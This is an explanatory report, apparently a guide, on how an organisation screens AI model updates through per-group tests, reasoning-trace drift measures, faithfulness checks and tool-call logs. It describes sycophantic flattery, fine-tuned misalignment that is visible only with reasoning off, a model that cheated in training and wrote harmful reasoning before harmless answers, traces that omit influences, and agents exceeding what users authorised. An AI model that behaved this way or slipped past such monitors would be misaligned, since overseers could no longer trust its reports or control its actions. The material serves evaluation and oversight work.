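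#### Newer commercial models

Large uneven changes also occur in commercial models. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can see an overall picture made up of small visual cues. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.9 points higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but gained 37 points on one family of tests and lost 33 on another.

An average may also leave out the behaviour an owner depends on. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, the three older Claude Opus versions dropped embedded tests but, like Opus 4.6, wrote working Rust, so a score for working code alone would have missed the dropped tests. The evidence for the three older versions comes from single runs of one task. Opus 4.6 kept every test in all ten of its runs, even though it wrote six different versions of the code. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo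 at the basic task of declaring or importing everything its code used.

In the study most relevant to the recruitment company, Gao and colleagues gave models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job adverts. The two applicants in each pair differed only in having a typically white or a typically black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points of all pairs in favour of white names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap.

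These models differ in size as well as age, so moving from one to the next isn't an ordinary update. The researchers also turned off reasoning and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Still, a company that had found a bias in the first model and told its recruiters to compensate for it would have made matters worse with the second. The company would need to repeat its tests on paired names after an update, however the average score changed.

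### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good overall results misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

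Before release, the update generally did well on standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the scores and the users' reactions, and released the update.

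OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and the measures it used in trials with users also included ratings. A model that had learned to please people would tend to score well on those ratings because of that fault.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the scores are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes, since it had not proactively announced this one.

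OpenAI has since begun testing new models on real conversations, although it doesn't present this as a response to the 2025 episode. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts undesired behaviour. The resulting forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of about ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

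The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's study used ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI employees' coding sessions, so it provides no direct evidence about job applications. The recruitment company can run a similar test by replaying past job applications through both versions.

### The cost of refusing a better model

Refusing an update has a drawback, as with the Llama grader. If the recruitment company rejects this one because of the 40 losses, it will keep getting wrong the 70 questions that the new version answers correctly. Over 10,000 similar questions, the old version would make 300 more errors than the new one. These errors are easy to overlook because nothing has changed for the applicants they affect.

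The longer an owner refuses updates, the more improvement they miss. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four successive OpenAI models on the same 615 questions about business cases. An owner still using GPT-4 Turbo would have missed a rise in the average score from 63.9% to 87.2% for GPT-5.4, and in the share of fully complete answers from 13% to 48%.

The company may be able to use both versions. If it sent applications with foreign qualifications to the old version and the rest to the new one, it would get 95 + 859 = 954 answers right, more than either version alone. It would first have to confirm the pattern on new questions, because it chose the group after seeing the results. By the time the supplier retired the old version, the company would also need better instructions for the new one or a person to check those applications.

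Sending at-risk cases back to the old version is harder when the owner doesn't know which cases those are. Sheng and Lu tried sending back the 10% of questions that looked riskiest, and accuracy clearly improved in only one of three trials. In the other two, the old version's mistakes cancelled out the benefit. They chose the signals for judging risk after seeing the results, so an owner would probably do worse.

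### When an average is enough

A high enough average score can show on its own that an update is safe, because the update can't cause more negative flips than the new version has errors. If the new version scores 930 out of 1,000, as many as 70 errors could be new. If it scores 998, at most two could be, and even if both involved foreign qualifications, that group's accuracy would drop by only two points. However, the test has to include enough cases from every group that matters, and its questions have to resemble real use.

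A higher average means fewer failures only when answers are simply right or wrong. In *HelpBench* (2026), which grades advice on privacy, safety and security, the best model averaged 87%, but 156 of its 2,250 answers scored below 65%. When answers are scored on a scale, an owner also has to look at the worst scores.

At more ordinary scores, a higher average is enough if mistakes do little harm, are easy to correct and are about equally harmful whoever they affect. The owner still needs to measure the gain on its own task and check that it exceeds random variation. Suppose the recruitment company also had a tool that suggested old job adverts for recruiters to reuse. A bad suggestion would waste a few seconds, and recruiters would benefit from having fewer of them overall. The company could reasonably accept an update to that tool based on the average alone, provided the tool could do nothing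 else.

A higher average score can't show that an update is safe for an assistant that reads job applications. If the assistant overlooks an applicant's nursing licence, that person can lose out on a job, and better answers about other applicants don't make up for that.

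## Can a change in reasoning be detected, and does it matter?

The recruitment company could score every group of applicants separately and still miss an update that changes how the assistant reaches its answers. Suppose the old version marked a nursing licence as valid because it found the licence number and expiry date in the application. The new version gives the same answers on all the test questions, but only because it treats anyone who works in a hospital as licensed, which is true of nearly all the test applicants.

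On one view, the company shouldn't care. Recruiters act on the answers, which affect whether applicants get a job. Reading the reasoning takes time, and people disagree about what good reasoning looks like. If the shortcut produces a wrong answer, testing the answers can catch it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj disagree. They imagine an agent that approves 73% of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons. Testing its outputs would not reveal the change, but someone who worked out the new reasons could exploit them. The recruitment company would have problems when a hospital porter applied for a nursing job.

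This disagreement is mostly about how complete the tests are. With enough porters in the test set, the answers alone would expose the shortcut. But no test set covers everything, and knowing the model's reasoning helps an owner work out which cases are missing. So a change in reasoning is worth looking for, provided the owner can see the reasoning and the visible text has something to do with how the model reaches its answers, neither of which is guaranteed with supplied models.

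### What an owner can see

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning trace, a processed version such as a supplier's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may leave out the point where the model hesitated or corrected itself, and so make the reasoning look more confident than it was.

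Owners of systems built on closed models usually get, at best, a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is never the raw trace, and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on raw traces from gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, but notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer them.

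A summary can also change when the model hasn't. For Claude 4 models, AWS's *Extended thinking* warns that the summarising model's instructions may change. A reply in an OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, reports that two older models sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools. It also says that OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models. The recruitment assistant always has tools, so its record of summaries would have had gaps on those older models.

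The length of the reasoning is a cruder signal, but an owner can measure it without seeing the text. Suppliers charge for reasoning by the token, a fragment of a word. According to AWS, customers pay for the full reasoning, not the shorter summary, so an owner can estimate from the bill how much the model reasoned.

| What the owner can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Raw trace, mainly from open models | Any computation the model doesn't write down |
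| Supplier's summary | Hesitation, corrections and discarded ideas |
| Number of reasoning tokens billed | What the model reasoned about |
| Reasoning settings | How much the model reasons on a particular case |
| Explanation given to the recruiter | Influences that the explanation leaves out |

### Turning reasoning into a number

Nobody at the company can read thousands of traces after every update. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a measure that reduces them to a single distance:

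1. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each trace into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simulation uses 128 numbers per trace.
2. The bank averages the vectors of the traces it collected during validation. This average, g, is the baseline.
3. It averages the vectors of the latest traces from live use, 100 of them in the simulation, to get p.
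4. It calculates the cosine distance between the two averages:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| × |p|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and p. D is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

D is never exactly 0 in practice, even for an unchanged agent, because both averages come from samples. The bank therefore needs a threshold that allows for chance. For a top-tier agent, it draws 500 traces at random from the validation set, allowing repeats, and separately draws another 100. It measures the distance between the averages of the two samples, repeats this 1,000 times, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the distances exceed. In the simulation, the threshold was about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees.

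The draws have to match the sample sizes used in live monitoring. A common shortcut is to split the 500 validation traces in half and measure the distance between the halves. With this method, roughly 90% of unchanged top-tier agents in the simulation exceeded the threshold, when only 5% should have.

This happens because smaller samples give noisier averages, and the chance part of the distance is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size. Live monitoring compares 500 traces with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. The shortcut compares 250 with 250, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. An unchanged agent's distance is therefore typically 1.5 times what the shortcut predicts. Chance differences largely average out across the 128 numbers in each vector, so the distance varies little between samples and nearly always exceeds a threshold set using the shortcut.

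For agents in the lowest tier, the same mistake makes the monitor too lax. They need only 50 validation traces, so the shortcut compares 25 traces with 25, which is much noisier than the real comparison of 50 with 100. One agent got a threshold of 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and the monitor underrated a change that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

A distance just above the threshold leads only to a human review of some recent traces. The bank suspends the agent if the distance is more than one and a half times the threshold, or if nobody resolves the review in time.

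In the simulation with matched samples, all ten unchanged agents stayed below their thresholds, and all seven altered agents exceeded theirs, by factors of 3.3 to 8.3. But Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the vectors at random and moved some of them by a large amount. The result therefore shows that the statistics work, but not whether a real change in an agent's reasons would move the vectors at all.

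The measure might miss the nursing shortcut. "Licence valid, number and expiry date on file" and "licence valid, currently works on a ward" are about the same subject and could get similar vectors. If a model gave the old reasons in shorthand, its vectors might change much more. Averaging can also hide a change if the traces for two groups of applicants shift in opposite directions. Narayanan and Nagaraj present the measure as a proxy that a bank can use to decide when to look more closely, which is about as much as it can support.

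### Monitoring one version and comparing two

This measure is for monitoring a version the bank has already adopted. When the supplier replaces the model, the banking rule discards the baseline because the new model may phrase its reasoning differently, which would make any distance from the old average hard to interpret.

An owner deciding whether to adopt an update needs the old traces for a different purpose, which is to compare the two versions directly. The recruitment company can give both versions the same applications and compare the traces pair by pair. It should also run a null test on the old version. Using the same applications rules out a common cause of false alarms, a change in the applications themselves. A live monitor, for example, might go off because the company had started recruiting lorry drivers.

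The overall distance will still be of little use, since almost any new model writes differently enough to exceed the null test. The company will learn more by asking specific questions about each trace, such as whether the model looked for an expiry date, compared the applicant with other people, or mentioned the applicant's age or family.

Suppose 270 of the old version's 300 traces mention checking the expiry date, and 268 do when the company runs it again, but only 150 of the new version's traces do. The company doesn't know whether anything is wrong, because the new version may be checking the date without writing it down. But it now has reason to add applications with expired licences to its tests. It should keep the old traces with its other test records.

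### How small a change a test can find

The 120-trace drop in that example is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller changes are harder to judge, and Kaplan has the most detailed analysis of how small a change this kind of test can detect. The October 2026 study measures answers instead of traces, looking for changes in a model's general tendencies, such as seeking more resources or access than its task needs, which Kaplan calls self-interest.

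The self-interest test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. Another model labels each answer as acceptable or not, and drift is the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

Kaplan first ran a null test in which 40 model configurations each answered every question twice. Their self-interest scores typically differed by about three points between the two rounds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about the number expected by chance. An owner who ran each version once and found a three-point change would have no reason to attribute it to the update.

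Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. This "minimum detectable drift" is 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. A measured difference normally counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push about half of the measurements below that cut-off. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8. An owner who wants a 95% detection rate has to accept a minimum about 29% larger or ask more questions.

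The minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of question groups, so halving it takes four times as many groups. Adding wordings of the same question helps much less, because a model tends to answer them alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity made the variance of a comparison up to three times what it would have been with independent answers. Counting each wording as an independent question would be the same mistake as the recruitment company putting one CV into six layouts and counting it as six applicants.

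The smallest detectable drift also depends on how much the model's answers vary. With 30 groups, Kaplan could detect a drift of about three points in a model that gave acceptable answers around 95% of the time. For models with more mixed answers, the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a five-point drift would have taken between 50 and 140 groups. A better grader would hardly have helped, since grading errors accounted for at most 16% of the variability.

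If the company's limit is a two-point drop but its test can detect only drops of six points or more, a result of "no change found" doesn't show that the update is within the limit.

### A change that appeared only without reasoning

To check that the test could find real drift, Kaplan created some by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers or reply directly. Kaplan trained each version on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows how far the self-interest score moved compared with a version trained only on correct answers. Negative numbers mean fewer acceptable answers.

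| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the drop of 1.2 points with reasoning on is indistinguishable from chance. With reasoning off, the score for the same weights dropped by 30.4 points. Similarly, 2% of the model's medical answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

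This strongly supports the view that stable answers can hide a change, but it also suggests that reading traces may not reveal one. Kaplan had the grader score the reasoning too, and at 75% it rated the reasoning acceptable in 94.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for the version trained on correct answers. The check was rough because Kaplan had validated the grader only on answers, but a person reading those traces would probably still have passed the model.

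Traces can reveal more in other cases. According to Kaplan's summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat during training. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, harmful reasoning came before a harmless final answer, so testing only the answers would have missed the harmful reasoning.

Very little reasoning was needed to suppress most of the drift in Qwen. In a separate run at 75%, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning but only five after 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), even though the model was usually cut off before finishing. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots may also have helped a little, but that result is uncertain. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more chance to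 take effect. Kaplan's experiments don't show which is right.

An owner watching token counts would have noticed that the model had been altered, but could hardly have told the harmless change from the harmful one. The original Qwen almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, compared with 40% for the version trained only on harmful advice.

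Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in two small open models, only one of which, Qwen, could reason before answering. The study didn't test any supplier's update. Suppliers have no reason to train a model on thousands of pieces of bad advice, and they test new versions before release. The drift may also have been less well hidden than the 1.2 points suggest, because the main experiment discarded replies in which the model ran out of tokens. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning short at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about four points appeared. The results show that a model can pass a test with reasoning on and badly fail the same test with reasoning off, but they give an owner no estimate of how often updates cause hidden drift.

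### When an update changes the default effort

An owner can turn reasoning on or off unintentionally by switching to a newer model. According to RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a copy of OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-5.1 did no reasoning unless the customer asked for it, while earlier models used medium effort by default. Anthropic's models have changed in the opposite direction. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* notes that a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs with it on Claude Sonnet 5, even if the request is otherwise unchanged.

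In both cases, an owner who relied on the default would get new weights and a new reasoning setting at once. If the results changed, the owner couldn't tell which was responsible. If they stayed the same, one change might be hiding the effect of the other. Suppose an update made the recruitment assistant more likely to judge candidates but also turned reasoning on, which kept the judgements out of its summaries. The company would see no difference until someone turned reasoning off, for example to save money, and the judgements appeared in the summaries.

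Lower effort can also cause ordinary mistakes without any hidden drift. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium in March 2026, after its own tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much faster replies. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change after nearly five weeks.

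The company can separate these effects by testing both versions at its normal setting and at the lowest setting the assistant might run on. In this invented example, the company counts how many of 1,000 summaries contain an evaluation that no recruiter asked for.

| | Normal effort | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 9 |
| New version | 5 | 61 |

The new version would have passed if tested only at normal effort. The 61 matters only if the assistant will ever run at the effort setting that produced it. Fixing the effort in the company's code reduces that risk but may not remove it, because some models adjust how much they reason on each request. According to AWS, Claude almost always reasons first at its default high effort, but at lower levels it may skip reasoning on simpler problems, and a two-page CV might well count as simple.

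Some suppliers don't let customers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has no current plans to offer that option for Astra. The owner then has to test at the lowest reasoning setting available, which may not expose everything that a test without reasoning would.

### Whether traces reflect the real reasons

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it may not:

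- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification.
- The model needs to write something in order to work the problem out, but the words don't describe the work.
- The words carry hidden information that an ordinary reader can't detect.

Each problem calls for a different test. To catch invented justifications, researchers add a hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. For the second problem, they alter or remove parts of the trace and check whether the answer gets worse. For the third, they reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

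The results so far are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it, and others in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. That isn't very reassuring for the recruitment company, because a capable model can probably tell whether a CV lists a nursing licence without reasoning. Its traces may therefore be least reliable on the routine questions that make up most of its work.

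*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses traces as evidence should first test whether they are faithful. If altering the trace rarely changes the answer, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. An owner who receives only summaries of the traces can't run that test, but can test with hints instead. The company could add "the hiring manager already likes this candidate" to half of its test applications. If the model's summaries of those applications became more favourable and the traces never mentioned the remark, the company would know that its traces can omit an influence of that kind.

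Some newer models' reasoning is less informative to an owner. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's traces revealed less about its behaviour than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when the traces were longer. But in one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the change. Anthropic likewise described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

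OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor at staying within security limits and its authorised tasks, so less informative traces don't mean worse behaviour. But they make comparisons between versions misleading. If the old version's traces mention an applicant's age in 30 cases and the new version's in five, the new version may be giving less weight to age, or it may be writing less.

Even a faithful trace is useful only if the reader can judge it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the smallest model assessed, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.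 In one case, the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a flaw that two human reviewers rejected because the flaw couldn't occur as described.

Their second experiment supports the view that only outcomes matter. A monitor that read the traces could detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. However, the set of cases was small, and the rule could work only because the hint's influence appeared in the answers. A company that wants a model to compare thousands of traces should therefore first plant some faults, including some that leave the answers unchanged, and test whether the model finds them. If the model finds no more than a comparison of answers does, reading the traces isn't worth the cost.

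### Which findings should reopen assurance

Most changes in reasoning should lead only to more testing. A large cosine distance, a jump in token use or a new style of summary shows that something has changed, but an improvement could produce any of these. A new reason in the traces is more useful, because the company can write tests in which the old and new reasons lead to different answers, as with the hospital porter. If the new version fails those tests, the failures are the grounds for reopening assurance.

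In exceptional cases, a change in reasoning is material by itself. The clearest case is when a claim in the assurance file depends on the reasoning traces. Suppose the company told a customer that its software scans every trace for mentions of age, religion or family. If the new version often returns empty traces, that safeguard no longer works, however good the answers are.

If the reasoning setting changes, the claims tested under the old setting also need retesting, unless the company can restore it. They also need retesting if the new version fails tests with reasoning off and billing records show that it sometimes answers applications without reasoning, because the same failures could be affecting real applicants.

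Traces can affect the classification too. If the new version regularly gives each applicant a score in its reasoning before it writes a neutral summary, the company should re-examine its claim that the assistant doesn't profile people. Whether the trace is faithful matters less here, because writing the score is already an evaluation of the applicant, even if the recruiter never sees it. But finding no scores wouldn't prove the company's claim, especially if it sees only the supplier's summary of the reasoning.

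## Does a change in tool selection change the risk?

An owner can observe a change in tool selection more directly than a change in reasoning. A reasoning trace may leave out what influenced the model, but the recruitment company's own software runs the assistant's tool calls and can log each one with its inputs. It is less clear whether a change in the calls matters when the answer stays the same.

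### One answer, several routes

Suppose a recruiter asks whether an applicant holds a nursing licence, and the assistant correctly answers yes. If its search tool covers the web as well as the company's files, it could have reached that answer in several ways:

| Route | What the assistant exposes | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the CV | One application | Nothing |
| Reads the CV and searches the web for the applicant's name | The name, to an outside search service | News or family photos may influence the summary |
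| Reads the CV and older applications | Other people's applications, to the model | The company pays for much more text |
| Reads the CV and ranks all the applicants | Every application for the vacancy | The recruiter may see a ranking nobody asked for |

A test of answers would give all four routes the same mark.

Side effects matter most when a tool can act. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way to weigh a deployed AI system's usefulness against its costs and risks. For high-volume customer support, it places the decisive boundary between writing text and having the authority to act. An assistant may draft an explanation of a refund, but a separate check should come before it issues the refund.

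A new version can also give people fewer chances to review its actions, even when its answer stays the same. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that Claude 4 models were good at calling several tools at once by default, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less likely to do so. If a person used to check each result before the next call, several calls could now run before anyone checks. Anthropic offers a setting that limits the model to one call at a time. GPT-5.6 can also write a small program that calls several tools in a row. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which also covers GPT-5.6, recommends ordinary calls instead when an action needs approval.

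An update can make an assistant's work harder for people to review even when its tool calls stay the same. Claude Opus 5 writes its notes between tool calls as ordinary text. Claude Fable 5.2 returns them in a different part of the reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and software that displays the notes needs a new setting to show them. Without it, a recruiter who used to stop the assistant on reading "next I'll rank the candidates" might no longer see that warning.

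### What suppliers tell developers

Suppliers describe some changes in tool use. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, which Anthropic says improves many results. Opus 4.7 also passes less work to subagents, additional AI agents that each handle part of a task. Anthropic advises developers who want more tool use to explain in their instructions when and why the model should use a tool.

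The change from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the newer model as readier to call tools and check its own work. However, Sonnet 5 is less likely to call tools with reasoning turned off, and it calls them substantially more at high effort in search and coding tasks. An owner can therefore alter the same model's pattern of tool calls by changing one setting.

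Effort can also matter in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort this model searches less than Fable 5 did and answers more from memory. If the recruitment assistant used to look up an unfamiliar foreign licence, it might now rely on outdated rules from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected requests, or telling the model to look up names it doesn't confidently recognise.

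Other changes affect how much the model does before it returns to the user. In Anthropic's tests of a coding product at high effort, Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own work, while Fable 5.1 did not on the same tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, and may delegate less than a developer wants.

A fall in tool calls doesn't necessarily mean the model skipped work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer whose financial models were nine percentage points more accurate than with Opus 4.8 and took a third fewer turns and tool calls. Anthropic chose the testimonial for a launch announcement, so the result may not be typical, but it shows why an owner has to check which calls disappeared.

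#### How far to follow the advice

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends keeping the current reasoning effort for the first trial and changing the instructions as little as necessary. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Opus 5 recommends testing the effort levels again rather than carrying over an old setting. Starting with OpenAI's approach is better for screening because the company screening the update can then attribute a difference to the new model. It can try other settings afterwards, as long as it repeats the comparison with the settings it will use.

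The ready-made instructions in these guides call for more caution. For Astra, OpenAI offers text that tells the model to "bias towards action", to treat phrases such as "help me" as requests to do the work, and not to ask permission for reversible tasks. Anthropic offers similar text for Fable 5.1, but warns that using it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

The supplier's advice to let the model take reversible steps without asking may suit a programmer who is tired of approving every step. But ranking candidates is reversible in the sense that the recruiter can ignore the list. If the company has pasted in that advice, a recruiter who writes "help me with these nurses" could get a ranking without requesting one. OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6 is closer to what the company needs. It requires confirmation before the model writes to external systems, destroys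 anything, buys anything or materially expands the task. The company would have to add ranking candidates to that list explicitly.

An update can also remove a control over tools. Fable 5 lets an owner force the model to call a particular tool, but Fable 5.2 rejects such requests with an error. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the instructions instead. If the company had forced a check of the nursing register before every summary, the model would probably still run the check when instructed to, but this would no longer be guaranteed. To keep the guarantee, the company's own code could run the check and give the model the result.

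That change would at least produce an error. Anthropic's 2025 guide to the Claude 4.5 models told customers to test in a development environment so they could handle such changes. A change in how readily the model calls a tool produces no error, so the company has to look for it.

### What to compare

The company should give both versions the same tasks, instructions, tools and effort setting, and compare the logs on:

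- which tools each version called, and how often
- the order of the calls, such as whether it read every application before ranking
- the inputs, such as one applicant's file or the whole folder
- the first use of any tool that the old version never called
- checks that the old version made and the new one skips, such as opening a scanned licence
- every call to a consequential tool, which here means ranking candidates or drafting a rejection

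One call that reads a whole folder can expose more data than ten calls that each read one CV, so counting calls isn't enough to assess the risk. To test the new version, the company needs working copies of its tools, filled with test data and cut off from real applicants. It can't rely on recorded tool results, because there will be none for a call that the old version never made.

OpenAI recommends that developers comparing two ways of calling tools measure total tokens, response time, cost, calls, turns and retries. It counts a reduction in these as an improvement only if the answer still passes the developer's tests. The same rule works for comparing two versions of a model.

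#### A single number for changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues suggest summarising an update with the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from normal use, and g is the outcome the version chose, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The owner estimates D as the share of test requests on which the outcomes differ.

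D does not distinguish improvements from failures, so a positive value only identifies requests to inspect. It also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so Abbas and colleagues would combine it with a test of correctness.

How useful D is for screening tool use depends on how the company defines an outcome. If the company records only whether the assistant answered, declined or asked for help, a summary with a ranking and one without both count as answers, so D is zero. The company should instead define the outcome as whether the assistant called the ranking tool.

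### The ranking tool in 500 tasks

The recruitment company runs both versions on 500 past tasks and records whether each version called the ranking tool.

| | New version ranked | New version did not rank |
|---|---|---|
| Old version ranked | 20 | 10 |
| Old version did not rank | 45 | 425 |

The old version ranked candidates in 30 tasks (6%) and the new version in 65 (13%), a rise of seven percentage points. Only the new version ranked candidates in 45 tasks, and only the old version did in ten. The versions therefore differed on 55 of the 500 tasks, so D is 11%. D is larger than the rise because it adds those two counts, while the rise is the difference between them.

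To find the range of increases consistent with these results, the company needs the standard error of the difference. With b = 45, c = 10 and n = 500, it is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(55 − 2.45) / 500 ≈ 1.45 percentage points

The 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 1.45, or about 4.2 to 9.8 points. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 500 tasks, the same totals would have given a wider interval, from about 3.4 to 10.6. Pairing narrows the interval because both versions face the same easy and difficult requests.

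McNemar's statistic, without the small correction used earlier for the licence questions, is:

(45 − 10)² / (45 + 10) ≈ 22.3

With the correction it is 21.0. Both values are far above the cut-off of 3.84, and chance alone would produce a value this high in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

D also needs a null test, which compares two runs of the old version. If those runs differed on 20 tasks, ten in each direction, D would be 4% without any update. About ten of the new version's 45 additional rankings could then be random, but the other 35 would still need an explanation.

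The company also has to read the tasks to see whether a ranking was requested. If a recruiter had asked for one in exactly the 30 tasks where the old version produced one, the new version ignored ten requests and ranked candidates 45 times without being asked. The company's written limit allows no unrequested ranking in a test, so even one would breach it, however small the average change.

#### What the extra rankings cost

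Abbas and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a request by adding the cost of running the model to the costs of retries, human review and failures, each multiplied by how often it occurs. If checking a ranking takes €5 of a recruiter's time, review costs an average of 30 cents per task with the old version and 65 cents with the new one. Over 10,000 tasks, the extra €3,500 could easily exceed any difference in what the supplier charges.

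Abbas and colleagues don't think every harm belongs in that sum. If a harm falls on people who never accepted the risk, they would by default cap its probability instead of putting a price on it. An applicant pushed to the bottom of the list by a bad ranking never accepted that risk, so the company shouldn't excuse more bad rankings because recruiters save time elsewhere. They would also apply the cap to each affected group separately, so the company should check whether the new rankings are concentrated in one kind of vacancy. Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but this part is sensible wherever one party gets the savings and another bears the harm.

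#### When a version never calls a tool

Suppose neither version drafted a rejection email in any of the 500 tasks. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no drafts would be (1 − r)^500. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.6%, so the test can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. At 0.6%, the assistant would draft about 60 rejections in 10,000 tasks.

Here the company can accept that uncertainty, because its code holds every draft until a recruiter approves it. For a tool without that hold, the company would need about 3,000 tasks with no calls to the tool to bring the upper limit on its call rate down to 0.1%, so removing the tool would usually be easier.

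### How models choose among tools

A more capable model doesn't necessarily choose its tools more carefully. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exceed what a user has authorised when nobody is trying to trick them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer and includes the contact details, but the agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

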